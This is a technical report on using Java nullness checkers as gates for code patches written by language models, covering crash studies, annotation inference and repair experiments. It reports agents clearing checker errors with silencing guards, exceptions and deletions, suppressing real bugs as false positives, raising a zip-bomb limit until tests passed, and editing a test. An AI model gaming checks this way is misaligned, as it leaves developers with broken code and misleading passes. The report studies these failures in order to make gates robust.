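Banerjee and colleagues conclude that none of the crashes came from NullAway's unsound assumptions about the code it checks. But NullAway also unsoundly assumes that unannotated methods never return null, and that assumption contributed to the 64 library crashes, the largest group. Switching to the Checker Framework with default settings would not have prevented all of these crashes, though its annotated copy of the Java standard library might have prevented some of the 38 in the first row.

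The fourth row shows a workaround that could also let a model's faulty patches through a gate. NullAway accepts a possibly null argument to a method like `checkNotNull` and treats the value as non-null afterwards. Programmers had used such calls to get past the checker, and those calls caused nearly five times as many traces as `@SuppressWarnings`. The Nullness Checker's default treatment of `requireNonNull` prevents this workaround.

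Crash data can show what a checker misses, but not how many crashes it prevented. Null pointer exceptions made up less than 5% of Uber's Android crashes, which is encouraging, but Uber had no earlier period to compare with because it had used one nullness checker or another for more than two years. The count also leaves out how many users each bug affected, and one bug can produce several traces. Even if the traces were independent, seeing no cases in 100 would be consistent with a true share of up to about 3%. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that codebases with more arrays or mutable objects might do worse.

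### Meta's before-and-after figures

Meta (2022) reports that the share of the Instagram Android app's code that complied with Meta's Nullsafe checker rose from 3% to 90% over 18 months. In the same period, the volume of null pointer exceptions in production fell by 27%. Individual product teams reported falls of 35% to 80%.

*Retrofitting Null Safety into Java* (2024), a workshop abstract about the same tool, reports a 35% to 80% drop in null errors in production generally and does not mention individual teams. The 27% figure is safer to quote because it refers to a named app and a stated period.

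Meta counted crashes by volume, so a single bug that affected many users could outweigh hundreds of rare ones. The company considers this a poor measure and suggests counting new unique crashes per release instead. It says this count improved "n-fold", but doesn't give n.

Nullsafe may not account for the whole 27% improvement. Meta had other reliability projects running at the time and says it can't attribute the improvement to the checker alone. It compared the trend with those for other types of crash, which makes a general improvement in the app a less likely explanation, but it published no details and had no control group. Hundreds of engineers also revised most of the app's code during the migration, and they may have noticed some bugs without the checker's help.

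Reaching 90% compliance removed only about a quarter of the exceptions. According to Meta, the remaining unsafe code caused a large share of the most frequent crashes, and others came from mismatches between the app and its servers. Nullsafe also makes unsound assumptions. When compliant code calls Meta's older, non-compliant code, it checks the call optimistically, because stricter approaches caused too much friction.

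Nullsafe instead checks calls to unreviewed third-party libraries pessimistically. Meta found that the added burden "was not prohibitive" and that safety improved, whereas Uber found pessimistic checking unusable. One likely reason for the difference is that Meta urged its developers to write nullness models for the libraries they used, so each library caused false positives only until someone modeled it. Meta's result supports using the strict library setting for a gate, especially since libraries were the largest source of crashes at Uber.

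Meta's *Translating Java to Kotlin at Scale* (2024) describes a project to convert roughly ten million lines of Java to Kotlin, partly because Kotlin's compiler checks nullness itself.

### How many known bugs the tools report

Tomassi and Rubio-González (2021), in *On the Real-World Effectiveness of Static Bug Detectors*, ran five tools on buggy code from 42 open-source Java projects. The code contained 102 null pointer bugs that programmers had already found and fixed, and each bug had a test that failed because of it. One of the tools, SpotBugs, the successor to FindBugs, was run at two levels of sensitivity.

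| Tool | Type of tool | Bugs found, out of 102 | Average null warnings per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eradicate | Nullness checker | 20 | 1,307 |
| Checker Framework | Nullness checker | 11 | 1,137 |
| Infer | Bug finder | 10 | 60 |
| SpotBugs, more sensitive | Bug finder | 9 | 111 |
| NullAway | Nullness checker | 5 | 122 |
| SpotBugs, less sensitive | Bug finder | 4 | 43 |

Together the tools found only 30 of the 102 bugs. The checker that is supposed to miss nothing found only 11. Its guarantee applies only to programs with no warnings, and these programs averaged more than a thousand warnings each. About half of the programs (53 of 102) contained no nullness annotations.

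Missing annotations also make it hard to tell whether a checker has found a bug. Suppose that nobody had annotated `find` in the `Directory` class:

```java
    Person find(String id) {
        return people.get(id);      // the checker reports an error here
    }

    String emailOf(String id) {
        return find(id).email();    // the program crashes here
    }
```

The checker assumes that `find` returns a non-null person, so it accepts `emailOf` and instead reports that the body of `find` may return null. A programmer then fixes the crash by adding a null test to `emailOf`.

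Tomassi and Rubio-González used four methods to match warnings to bugs, then inspected each match by hand. Three of the methods would miss this warning. It isn't near the lines that the fix changed, it doesn't disappear after the fix because `find` is still wrong, and it isn't in the stack trace because `find` had already returned when the program crashed. The fourth method, which looks for warnings on any line that the failing test executed, would match it to the bug, but a person would then have to recognize it as the cause.

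With `@Nullable` on `find`, the checker would report the error where the crash occurs. To see how much annotations help, Tomassi and Rubio-González had IntelliJ infer them for 40 of the programs and reran every tool except Infer. The Checker Framework found two more bugs, Eradicate found three more, and NullAway found none. IntelliJ missed some annotations that mattered, so these results probably understate how many more bugs the tools would find in properly annotated programs.

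The study is reasonable evidence of what happens when a team runs a checker on an old codebase and reads the warnings. It is much weaker evidence of how a gate would work on a project that already passes the checker. The sample also includes only bugs that a test had exposed, whereas a checker should help most with inputs that nobody thought to test.

### Whether soundness is worth its cost

Banerjee and colleagues argue that a checker needs to prevent nearly all the crashes that occur in practice, and that strict soundness beyond that mostly adds work for programmers. A slow checker can't run on every build, and extra annotations discourage teams from adopting it. In Sonar's *Taming Null Dereferences with Pluggable Type Systems*, NullAway's developers add that errors are far more useful when they appear in a programmer's local build than later on a build server.

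Dietl and colleagues think it is unrealistic to expect no false positives from any tool that handles real code. They would rather have programmers suppress some warnings, because the checker's proof and a limited amount of human reasoning then together provide a guarantee. They also value clear rules because, in their experience, people who don't understand how a tool arrives at a warning tend to ignore it or misuse it. According to the Checker Framework manual, the framework's analysis detects more defects than unsound tools such as SpotBugs and Error Prone.

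The 2021 study only weakly supports that last claim. The Checker Framework found 11 bugs and SpotBugs at most 9, but the Checker Framework issued ten times as many null warnings. Eradicate, which is unsound, found the most bugs. NullAway's developers have the better evidence for human-written Android code like Uber's. Dietl and colleagues themselves say that the time needed to annotate all of an old codebase is usually better spent improving it in other ways.

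### When a model writes the patch

Much of the case against soundness is that it takes up programmers' time, which is less of a concern when a model does the work. The 122 extra warnings that Banerjee and colleagues inspected would waste a person's effort, but a model could try to resolve each one with an annotation or a small rewrite.

Retrying also makes an unsound checker riskier. Suppose that on each attempt, a model writes a good patch that the gate accepts with probability g, and a patch with a null error that the gate misses with probability b. The gate rejects everything else. With a single attempt, a bad patch gets through with probability b. If the model keeps trying until the gate accepts something, and the attempts are independent, the probability rises to

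b / (g + b)

With g = 0.6 and b = 0.02, the increase is from 2% to about 3%. On a hard task with g = 0.1 and the same b, it is from 2% to 17%. A sound checker whose conditions hold keeps b at zero for the null errors it covers. The attempts aren't actually independent, because the model sees the error messages, which may lead it to a proper fix or, as with some of the students, to a way around the checker.

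We can't tell from Uber's crash data how large b would be for a model, because Uber's programmers mostly wrote code in a style that happened to fit NullAway's assumptions. A model's code may not fit them when the model is editing to clear an error.

Compile time is still a problem because every retry needs another check. A team could run NullAway while the model works and the Checker Framework only on the final patch. That would give the model quick feedback and still put a stricter check before the merge. But nullness checkers interpret annotations in what Meta calls "subtly incompatible ways", so the team would have to keep the project's annotations compatible with both.

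## Annotating a codebase so that patches can be checked

Both checkers compare a patch with the annotations around it, and many Java projects have none. In the unannotated version of `Directory` above, the checker reports the old error inside `find` and accepts the faulty `emailOf`. A gate that rejects a patch when the checker reports any error would reject every patch to this project, even good ones, while a gate that counts only new errors would accept the faulty `emailOf`. Excluding `Directory` from the check wouldn't help, because the checker would still trust the signature of `find`.

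Writing the annotations by hand takes time. *Practical Inference of Nullability Types* (Karimipour, Pham et al., 2023) cites an average of about 13 annotations per thousand lines in open-source projects that use NullAway, and up to 46 in one of them. At the average rate, a project of 200,000 lines needs about 2,600. Inference tools can write many of these.

### Three ways to infer annotations

NullAway Annotator, the tool that Karimipour, Pham and colleagues built, searches for annotations that reduce the number of errors:

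1. It runs NullAway and picks out the errors that a `@Nullable` could remove, such as null flowing into a non-null field. Dereference errors don't qualify.
2. For each one, it adds the `@Nullable` and runs NullAway again. If new errors appear that more `@Nullable` annotations could remove, it adds those too, up to a set depth.
3. It keeps the additions if the total number of errors hasn't risen.
4. It repeats this until it finds no new annotations to try, then suppresses the errors that remain.

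Here is a case where it keeps nothing:

```java
class Directory {
    private Person admin = null;    // error: null in a non-null field

    void setAdmin(Person p) { admin = p; }
    String contact() { return admin.email(); }
    String footer() { return "Sent by " + admin.email(); }
}
```

Making `admin` nullable would remove one error but cause two more at the calls to `email()`, so the tool keeps the type unchanged and puts `@SuppressWarnings("NullAway")` on the field. The team can then turn on NullAway immediately and have it check all later changes outside the suppressed code. But `admin` is still declared non-null even though it contains null at first, so the gate will also accept any later patch that calls `admin.email()` before the field is set.

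Running NullAway separately for every candidate annotation would be slow, and larger programs needed over 1,000 builds. Because checking is modular, an annotation on a field can affect only the code that uses that field. The tool therefore tests many unrelated annotations in one build, which made it 6.1 times faster on average. It removed 69.5% of NullAway's errors on average, and Uber has used it to turn on checking for 160 modules with 1.3 million lines of code.

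The Checker Framework's own tool, whole-program inference, chooses annotations by tracking values instead of counting errors. UW PLSE's *Pluggable type inference for free* (2024) describes the tool as a loop around the type inference that the checker already does inside each method, which lets it work for other pluggable type checkers too. On each run, it collects the types of all the values that flow into a field, parameter or return type and records the most specific type that covers them, so a single possibly null value is enough to produce `@Nullable`. The tool passes these annotations to the next run, since a new annotation on one method can change the result for another, and stops when two consecutive runs produce the same annotations. For the class above, it would mark `admin` as `@Nullable`, and the checker would then report both calls to `email()`.

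In *Inferring Pluggable Types with Machine Learning*, Siddiqui and Kellogg (2024) trained a neural network, NullGTN, to put annotations where a person would. Its input is a graph that keeps the parts of the program's syntax tree relevant to nullness and links the places where the same name occurs. The training data covered more than 32,000 classes, many of which people had probably annotated only as documentation. NullGTN doesn't run a checker, and it can annotate a library's public methods even if nothing in the library calls them.

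### Adopting a checker also changes the code

Researchers had tested whole-program inference and NullGTN by deleting the annotations from projects that already used a checker and counting how many each tool restored. Whole-program inference restored 39% and NullGTN restored 89%. In *A New Approach to Evaluating Nullability Inference Tools*, Karimipour, Arvan and colleagues (2025) suspected that this test was too easy because developers had already changed the code to satisfy the checker.

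Researchers found nine projects whose history showed when the developers had adopted a nullness checker. They took the versions from just before and just after adoption, removed the nullness annotations from both, and compared the remaining code. The developers had added 299 `@Nullable` annotations and made 286 changes to the code itself. These changes included 81 new null tests, 23 new initial values for fields, 20 new methods or constructors, and some rewritten `if` and loop conditions. Many of the changes affect what a program does, though some, such as the 31 additions of `final`, don't.

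The changes also made the tools appear more effective. When Karimipour, Arvan and colleagues ran NullAway Annotator on Picasso, an Android image library, 14 errors remained in the earlier version and 2 in the later one. The drop was smaller in most projects, and one project had more errors after adoption, apparently because of unrelated new code. Three projects had used another nullness tool before, so the study may understate how much a first adoption changes.

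The migration is therefore itself a series of risky patches. If a model carries it out, it will add null tests and default values throughout the project before the gate is working. Those edits need tests and review, and it helps to commit them separately from the annotations.

### How the tools compare

Karimipour, Arvan and colleagues then ran all three tools on 255 Java programs from GitHub, totaling 1.44 million lines. They had no correct annotations to compare against, so they used several indirect measures. For the first, two of the researchers judged 300 cases in which one tool disagreed with the other two.

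| Measure | NullAway Annotator | Whole-program inference | NullGTN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times it was right when it disagreed with the other two, out of 100 | 71 | 27 | 22 |
| Average change in NullAway's errors | −50% | +21% | +118% |
| Average change in the Checker Framework's errors | −25% | +68% | +93% |
| Missed annotations, out of 312 places that held null at run time | 17 | 3 | 81 |

The researchers rate NullAway Annotator the best overall. The sample leaves out every case in which the tools agreed, so the scores in the first row aren't accuracy rates. Of the 41 wrong annotations that only NullGTN added, 21 were easy to spot because they were on primitive types, which can't hold null.

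The last row matters most for a gate, although it comes from only 33 programs. NullAway Annotator missed 17 places, 11 because NullAway treats unannotated libraries as never returning null and 6 because the annotation would have raised the error count. At each of those places, a gate using NullAway could accept a patch that dereferences null. Whole-program inference missed very few, but it often marked a field as nullable when the program always sets it before use. Those extra annotations produce false positives, which take effort to resolve but don't hide crashes. If a model will work through the errors anyway, whole-program inference is probably the safer starting point.

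No annotation tool removes all of a codebase's nullness errors. Karimipour, Joos and colleagues ran NullAway Annotator on 12 projects that had never used NullAway, with 338,000 lines in total, and 1,119 errors remained, or 24.8% of the initial number. The count ranged from 13 in the smallest project to 453 in the largest. The remaining errors have to be suppressed or fixed by changing the code, which a language model can attempt.

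### Annotations that match the code but not the intent

The Checker Framework manual advises programmers to treat annotations as a specification. If an inference tool derives the annotations from the code, checking the code against them can no longer reveal some mistakes.

Suppose that a project keeps a log of who opened a confidential file, and the team intends every line to name a person:

```java
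class AccessLog {
    private final List<String> lines = new ArrayList<>();

    void record(String email) {
        lines.add("Opened by " + email);
    }
}
```

Elsewhere, the program calls `log.record(directory.emailOf(id))`. This is a bug, because `emailOf` returns null for an unknown id. With `record` as written, the checker reports an error there because the call passes a possibly null value to a non-null parameter.

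Given the same call, whole-program inference changes the parameter to `@Nullable String email`. This removes the error without causing a new one, because Java lets a program join null to a string and `record` never dereferences `email`. NullAway Annotator would keep the annotation too, since it lowers the error count. The program now passes the check, but the log contains the line "Opened by null". The gate will also accept every later patch that passes null to `record`, which it would have rejected under the original signature.

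The checker's soundness doesn't depend on who wrote the annotations. If a program passes the check, its code agrees with its annotations and it never throws a null pointer exception, but the annotations may not be what the developers wanted.

A better inference tool wouldn't necessarily avoid this. Karimipour, Arvan and colleagues define the best annotations for a complete program by what happens when it runs, so a parameter should be `@Nullable` if the program can ever read null from it. By that definition, `@Nullable` is the right annotation for `record`, because the buggy call passes null. They acknowledge that their principles don't fully capture what developers intend.

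Inferred annotations can also be too strict. If every current call to a method passes a non-null value, whole-program inference treats the parameter as non-null, even if the documentation allows null. The gate will then reject a correct patch that passes null. The same can happen with an interface whose existing implementations all return non-null values. These mistakes at least produce an error that somebody can investigate.

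A language model can use documentation and names in addition to code, so it might work out that `record` should never receive null. But if it writes the annotation and the code together, one misunderstanding can put the same mistake in both, and the check will pass. It is safer to settle the annotations before the model writes the code, and to have somebody who knows the project approve those on public methods. It also helps to follow the manual's advice for libraries, which is to annotate what is documented and not assume that null is allowed or forbidden where the documentation doesn't specify.

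### Adopting a checker package by package

A team doesn't have to annotate the whole project before using the gate. JSpecify, a standard set of nullness annotations for Java, includes two for gradual adoption. `@NullMarked` makes the unannotated types in a class or package non-null, with a few exceptions. `@NullUnmarked` exempts a part that nobody has annotated yet, and types there have what JSpecify's *user guide* calls unspecified nullness. Spring's *null safety* guide describes a NullAway setting, `OnlyNullMarked`, that limits checking to marked packages. The Checker Framework can limit its reports to chosen classes with `-AonlyDefs`.

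Suppose that `Directory` is in an annotated package called `people`, and `Mailer` is in an unannotated one called `mail`. After a clean check, the gate can claim that code in `people` won't throw a null pointer exception by misusing null, as long as two things hold:

- Code outside `people` passes in only values that the signatures in `people` allow.
- Any unannotated code that `people` calls returns only values that its own signatures allow.

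The gate can claim nothing about `mail`. A patch to either package could introduce the earlier `Mailer` error, and the gate would accept it.

The Checker Framework manual recommends starting with the packages that depend on the least other code. Most calls out of a checked package then go to code that the team has also checked, which makes the second condition easier to meet. The first condition remains unverified until the team checks the callers. Until then, public methods in `people` can call `requireNonNull` on their non-null parameters. The program still crashes if `mail` passes null, but at the boundary, before the null reaches a field.

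The gate should record which changed files it checked and send the rest to a person. It should also treat a patch that removes `@NullMarked` or adds `@NullUnmarked` as a suppression. Partial adoption can last a long time. OmegaT's *Adoption of JSpecify for Null-Safety* (2025) records a decision that the translation program's developers made in November 2025. They still listed it as partially implemented in August 2026.

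### How far JSpecify makes annotations portable

NullAway, IntelliJ and the Checker Framework all accept JSpecify's `@Nullable` and `@NonNull`, so a team can combine these tools without annotating everything twice.

The defaults are less consistent. According to JSpecify's list of tools, as of October 2025 the Checker Framework didn't recognize `@NullMarked` or `@NullUnmarked`. This often makes no difference, because the Checker Framework treats most unannotated types as non-null anyway, but it matters for generic classes. The Checker Framework lets `class Box<T>` hold nullable values, while JSpecify requires marked code to declare `class Box<T extends @Nullable Object>`. According to the same list, NullAway didn't yet analyze generics and IntelliJ had some problems with them.

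Tools that follow the JSpecify standard can still report different errors for the same code, because the specification allows a tool to use other sources of information or to treat code of unspecified nullness as non-null.

JSpecify also lacks many of the annotations that help the Checker Framework prove code safe, such as `@EnsuresNonNull`. Without them, the Checker Framework would report more false positives, and the team would need more suppressions. According to JSpecify's migration advice, other tools mostly don't recognize these annotations, and it suggests that projects that need them use both JSpecify's set and the Checker Framework's.

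Suppressions are only partly portable between checkers. JetBrains (2025), which makes IntelliJ, reports that IntelliJ now recognizes some of NullAway's suppression names and that recent versions of NullAway accept IntelliJ's. A shared set of names for all tools was still under discussion. A gate that searches patches only for `@SuppressWarnings("NullAway")` would therefore miss `@SuppressWarnings("NotNullFieldNotInitialized")`, an IntelliJ name that NullAway now accepts.

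## Experiments in which language models edit code to satisfy a checker

Karimipour and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.1 with its reasoning mode off, try to repair all 1,119 errors that NullAway Annotator had left in their 12 projects. In one part of the experiment, they used only the compiler and NullAway to select which patches to keep. They then ran the projects' own tests to look for problems those checks had missed. No published experiment appears to come closer to testing a nullness gate on patches written by a model.

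### How NullRepair works

The researchers built a system called NullRepair, which takes the model through a flowchart. To draw it, they worked through 200 leftover errors from three of the projects by hand, wrote down each question a person would have to answer before fixing the error, and added a branch whenever an error didn't fit. NullRepair then handles each error like this:

1. It tries a few fixed rewrites, which don't involve the model. If `x` may be null, for example, `x.equals(y)` becomes `Objects.equals(x, y)`, which doesn't throw an exception for null.
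2. It asks the model whether the error is a false positive. The prompt contains the method with the error, and the model answers yes, no or unsure. If the model is unsure, it can ask for more code. If it answers yes, NullRepair adds a non-null cast and leaves the rest of the method alone.
3. If a possibly null value flows into a non-null location, NullRepair marks that location `@Nullable`, reruns NullAway and sends each new error back to step 1.
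4. Otherwise it asks the model to rewrite the method, and shows it places in the project that use the same field or method without causing an error.

Step 2 lets the model read the body of a called method, which a modular checker does not do when it checks the caller. In the earlier example, where `handle()` dereferences `session` after calling `check()`, the model can ask for the body of `check()` and find the null test there.

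The researchers illustrate step 4 with a program that displays a map. A controller calls `move(user.getMapView().getCenter())`, although `getMapView()` may return null. Another class, `Dashboard`, tests the same method for null and returns the point (−1, −1) if there is no map. NullRepair puts that code in the prompt, and the model writes a matching test in the controller. The patch follows the project's conventions but may still be wrong, because `Dashboard` returns (−1, −1) to callers that can recognize it, whereas the controller moves to that point.

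The fixed rewrites can change behavior too. One replaces `x.toString()` with `String.valueOf(x)`, which returns the string "null" when `x` is null. A program that used to crash at that line then continues with the wrong text, similar to the "Opened by null" entry in the access log.

### NullAway as the gate

The researchers compared NullRepair with two simpler approaches that used the same model. The first, SinglePrompt, sends the model one prompt containing the error and the 20 lines of code on either side, or the whole method if that is shorter. The second, mini-SWE-agent, is an open-source coding agent that ranked among the best on a benchmark of real GitHub issues. It could explore the whole project, edit any file, and run the build and NullAway to check its work. NullRepair and the agent each had a limit of 50 prompts and $0.50 per error.

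For each approach, the researchers first tried every patch separately on the original project. They then ran a second version, called "combined", which works like a gate. In this version, they took the errors one at a time and kept a patch only if the project still compiled, the error was gone and no new unresolved error had appeared. Each later patch started from the project with the accepted patches already applied. They did not use tests to decide which patches to keep, so running the tests afterwards measures what a gate consisting only of the compiler and NullAway lets through.

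| | NullRepair | mini-SWE-agent | SinglePrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches that didn't compile | 63 | 64 | 120 |
| Patches that compiled but caused a new nullness error | 221 | 154 | 154 |
| Errors resolved, each patch tried by itself | 696 (62%) | 853 (76%) | 777 (69%) |
| Errors resolved, combined | 704 (63%) | 878 (78%) | 802 (72%) |
| Failing tests after the combined run, out of 15,003 | 35 (0.2%) | 1,233 (8.2%) | 2,822 (18.8%) |

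NullRepair resolved the fewest errors of the three approaches but had by far the fewest failing tests. According to Karimipour and colleagues, the other two resolved more errors mainly by adding guard conditions and `throw` statements that silence an error without addressing its cause.

Being able to run NullAway didn't make the agent's patches safe. They cleared more errors than SinglePrompt's or NullRepair's but still broke over a thousand tests. That was fewer than half as many as SinglePrompt's patches broke, perhaps because the agent could read the rest of the project before editing. NullRepair's patches broke fewer tests than the agent's, but it used about as many prompts per error (9.6 against 9.2), so the number of prompts doesn't explain the difference. NullRepair probably did better because it checks whether the value can really be null, and how other code treats it, before the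 model may rewrite anything.

NullRepair also made wider changes. It produced 62 patches that edited more than one file, resolved the error and caused no new errors or test failures, compared with 12 from the agent and none from SinglePrompt. Wider edits create more chances for mistakes, which may be why NullRepair caused more new nullness errors than the others.

### How much the test failures show

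Many of the failures come from one project, jadx, which turns Android apps back into Java source code. The agent's patches broke 628 tests there, and SinglePrompt's broke 647. Without jadx, the agent's total falls by about half to 605 and SinglePrompt's falls to 2,175, compared with at most 35 for NullRepair. The agent's total is still at least 17 times NullRepair's.

Test failures are also an imprecise measure of harmful patches. One exception in a method that most tests call can make hundreds of them fail, so the agent's 1,233 failures may come from far fewer harmful patches. Conversely, some of the projects have few tests, and a harmful patch there may not cause any failures. A game library, libgdx, contributed 453 of the 1,119 errors, so the overall percentages depend heavily on how each approach did there.

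A real gate would normally run the tests too, so it would have stopped the patches that broke them. The test counts can't show how many bad patches would remain.

### Three patches that removed the error

The paper describes several patches in enough detail to follow what went wrong. In simplified form, this one concerns a method that looks up a channel:

```java
Channel getChannel(Descriptor d) {
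    for (Channel c : channels) {
        if (c.id == d.id) return c;
    }
    throw new IllegalStateException("Channel not found");  // was: return null;
}

void addChannel(Descriptor d) {
    if (getChannel(d) == null) {
        channels.add(new Channel(d));
    }
}
```

The original `getChannel` method returned null when it found no channel, although its return type was non-null, so NullAway reported an error. Both SinglePrompt and the agent replaced `return null` with code that throws an exception, which removed the error. But `addChannel` creates a channel only after `getChannel` has returned null, so every attempt to add a new channel now throws an exception.

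Marking the return type `@Nullable` would have kept `addChannel` working, but it would have caused a new error at any caller that used the result without checking it for null. NullRepair used up its prompts on this error and proposed no fix. Karimipour and colleagues consider proposing no fix the better outcome, even though their scoring counts this error as a failure for NullRepair and a success for the other two.

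Throwing an exception with a clear message was a good choice for `require` in the directory project because the method was new and all of its callers needed a person. `getChannel`, however, already had a caller that relied on getting null. A model has to read the callers to tell the two situations apart.

In another case, the class `TaskModel` had a `status` field with no initial value. A null status can mean that nobody has initialized the task yet. The two simpler approaches set the field to `SCHEDULED` initially, which removes the error but makes a task look scheduled before anyone has scheduled it. Unlike the exception in `getChannel`, this mistake produces no error when the program runs.

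The last case comes from Glide, an image library for Android. One of its classes has a method `clear()` that sets the field `resourceClass` to null so the object can be reused. The field's type was non-null, so NullAway reported the assignment. SinglePrompt deleted the assignment, so the object keeps its old value after a reset, which can waste memory and cause later code to use the wrong value. The agent also changed what `clear()` does. NullRepair marked the field `@Nullable`, kept the assignment, and added non-null casts where a value is needed. The reviewers thought its patch was likely acceptable, though each cast is safe only if no code reaches it after `clear()` runs.

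Both nullness rules allow code to throw an exception, choose a default or leave a field unchanged, so a stricter checker would also have accepted these edits.

Moderne's rules, which don't use a model, mark a method `@Nullable` if it may return null, and a field `@Nullable` if the program assigns a possibly null value to it. Going by their documentation, these rules would have left both `addChannel` and `clear()` working. The `requireNonNull` calls around the newly nullable values would leave any crashes in place, but the tool would not have added new behavior in these two places. For a project whose main goal is to switch a checker on, fixed rules may therefore be a safer start than a model, and the model can then work on the `requireNonNull` calls one at a time.

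### What the reviewers thought of the patches

To judge quality beyond the tests, two of the researchers independently compared the three patches for each of 75 errors, without knowing which approach had written which patch. They rated 39% of NullRepair's patches as likely acceptable to a developer, compared with 21% and 24% for the two simpler approaches. They thought a developer would probably reject a substantial number of patches from each approach.

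NullRepair's patches broke only 35 of 15,003 tests, but fewer than half of the patches reviewed seemed ready to merge. Passing both the checker and the tests is evidently much easier than passing review.

The exact percentages deserve some caution, partly because the reviewers had built NullRepair. Hiding the source of each patch helps, but a patch with several non-null casts may have been easy to recognize. Before the reviewers discussed their differences, their Cohen's kappa was only 0.18, where 0 means two raters agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 means they always agree. Since even the people who built the system agreed so little on whether a nullness repair was acceptable, other reviewers could well arrive at different percentages.

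The reviewers preferred NullRepair's patch for 28 of the 75 errors. In 21 of those cases, they preferred it because it suppressed a false positive, while the other patches changed code that was already correct. In the remaining 7, they preferred it because it made coordinated changes in several places. A gate that banned all suppressions would have rejected those 21 patches, and the model would have had to write guards like those in the other patches.

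For 21 errors, the reviewers preferred at least one of the other patches to NullRepair's. NullRepair's patch was too complicated to follow in 3 cases, was less idiomatic in 7, and contained an unrelated change or unnecessary check in another 7. In the remaining 4, NullRepair had misclassified a real error as a false positive, or the reverse.

The other 26 were ties for best, many of them between poor patches. In 12 of them, all three approaches failed to account for how the program initializes or assigns a value. In 5, the fault was an unsuitable annotation from the inference tool, and none of the three identified it as the problem. A model given an error message together with a set of annotations seems likely to treat the annotations as correct, which is another reason to have a person approve them first.

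### Real errors behind a cast

The review also measures how well the model recognizes false positives. The researchers used the reviewers' comments and discussions to determine the correct answer for each of the 75 errors.

| | NullRepair called it a false positive | NullRepair called it a real error |
|---|---|---|
| False positive (42) | 33 | 9 |
| Real error (33) | 6 | 27 |

More than half of the errors were false positives, so a system that "fixed" every error would have changed a lot of correct code. But 6 of the 39 errors that NullRepair classified as false positives were real, and suppressing any of them could let a null through, as `castNonNull` did in the badge example. The sample is small, and the reviewers were unsure about some cases. Still, about 15% of the suppressions were wrong, which is far too many for a gate to accept them without human review.

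Other researchers have found the same weakness in models that judge warnings. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) uses 200 warnings about Android kernel drivers, 40 of which are confirmed bugs. Every model tested dismissed some of the confirmed bugs when it made the final decision about which warnings to dismiss. One execution that triggers the error is enough to confirm a bug, but to dismiss a warning safely, you have to know that no execution can trigger it. A model's explanation can't establish that, however sensible it sounds.

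That study gives the model a different job. The model finds the relevant code and builds a small test harness around it, and Frama-C, an analysis tool for C, then determines whether the error is possible. Across four models, this method dismissed between 48.8% and 63.8% of the 160 false alarms and none of the 40 bugs. A nullness gate could divide the work similarly by requiring the model to propose an annotation such as `@EnsuresNonNullIf` for the checker to verify before the model may ask for a cast.

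### An agent that has to pass three checks

Two people who worked on NullRepair also developed the SonarQube agent described in *CodeCureAgent*. The agent classifies a warning and writes a fix or a suppression. An automatic approver then builds the project, reruns SonarQube to confirm that the warning is gone and no new one has appeared, and runs the tests. If any of these steps fails, the agent gets the error output and tries again, for up to 40 rounds.

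The researchers ran it with GPT-4.1 mini on 1,000 warnings from 106 Java projects, covering 291 rules. It produced a patch that passed all three checks for 968 of the warnings, taking about four minutes and costing about 3 cents each. One researcher then inspected one warning per rule by hand and judged that the agent had both classified and handled 251 of the 291 correctly (86.3%).

They also measured what each check contributes, by removing the checks one after another:

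| Checks in use | Accepted patches that all three checks would pass | Accepted patches that the full set would reject |
|---|---|---|
| Build, SonarQube and tests | 968 | 0 |
| Build and SonarQube | 961 | 9 |
| Build only | 861 | 123 |
| None | 751 | 249 |

The checks both stop bad patches and help the agent write good ones. Feedback from all three checks raised the number of good patches from 751, with no checks, to 968.

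Leaving out the tests let in only 9 more bad patches, whereas skipping them did much more harm in the NullRepair study. I think this is mostly because the tasks differ. Of the 1,000 warnings, 87.7% concerned "code smells", meaning untidy or confusing code, and a patch for one of these usually shouldn't change what the program does. In a nullness repair, the model often has to decide what the program does when a value is missing, and this is where it guessed wrong.

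The zero in the first row also follows from the table's definition of bad, which covers only what the three checks catch. Manual inspection of 100 warnings that the agent had called false positives found that 19 were real. The checks could not catch these mistakes because suppressing a warning always passes the build and the tests. The rate is close to NullRepair's 6 in 39, which came from a different model and a different checker.

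Feedback from tests can also affect a fix in unexpected ways. One SonarQube warning concerned code that unpacks compressed files without any limit, which lets an attacker send a small file that expands enormously. The agent added a limit on the compression ratio, but two tests failed because their files exceeded it, so the agent raised the limit until they passed. The final value may be reasonable, but the agent chose it to satisfy tests that nobody had written with an attacker in mind.

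In another case, the agent changed a line separator, found that a test relied on the old one, and edited the test. The researchers agree that the test was faulty. But tests in a gate are an independent check only if the model can't edit them or a person approves its edits.

### Enforcing types while the model writes

In all of these experiments, the model finishes a patch before anything checks it. *LACUNA* (2026) describes a similar agent system for Scala. Before each piece of model-written code runs, the compiler checks it against the type that the surrounding program expects and returns any errors so that the model can try again.

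Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, enforce the type rules earlier, while the model is still writing. A language model writes code in tokens, short pieces of text, and picks each one according to a set of probabilities. Their method allows a token only if the program so far could still become a well-typed program. If L is the set of well-typed programs, the acceptable beginnings are

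Lᵖ = { s | there is some s′ such that s followed by s′ is in L }

When the model picks a token that would take the program outside Lᵖ, the method sets that token's probability to zero and picks again. With one of the smaller models, the first choice kept the program inside Lᵖ 99.4% of the time.

Suppose the model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number. An ordinary syntax check would accept `, 10)` next, which is what CodeLlama 34B wrote. The type-based method rejects it because `parseInt` needs a string. It then searches for operations that turn a number into a string, finds `.toString()`, and lets the model continue with that.

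The researchers tested six open models on TypeScript versions of two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. About 94% of the compilation errors in the models' unconstrained code were type errors, and the rest were syntax errors. When the models wrote solutions from scratch, the method reduced compilation errors by 74.8% on HumanEval and 56.0% on MBPP, but it raised the share of solutions that passed the tests by only about 3.5% in relative terms. For the strongest model, Qwen2.5 32B, the number of HumanEval solutions that didn't compile fell from 17 to 2, and the share that passed rose from 79.6% to 81.8%.

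One of their tasks resembles a gate that returns errors to the model. The model had to repair a program that didn't compile, given the compiler's message. The method helped more on this task, raising the number of repairs that passed the tests by a relative average of 37%. With type constraints, Qwen2.5 32B left only 13 of 292 HumanEval programs unable to compile, but only 71.2% passed their tests, so about a quarter of its repairs satisfied the type checker and were still wrong.

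Forcing a model to satisfy a type rule can also make it generate makeshift code. In one example, a function used a loop to find a number's largest divisor but had no return value if the loop found nothing. The method forced the model to add another statement, and it added `return 1`. This was a sensible answer for the problem, but the type rule would have accepted any number. In another example, the method stopped CodeLlama from calling a nonexistent `sort` function. The model called `toString` instead, then kept adding string operations to the same line and never finished the program.

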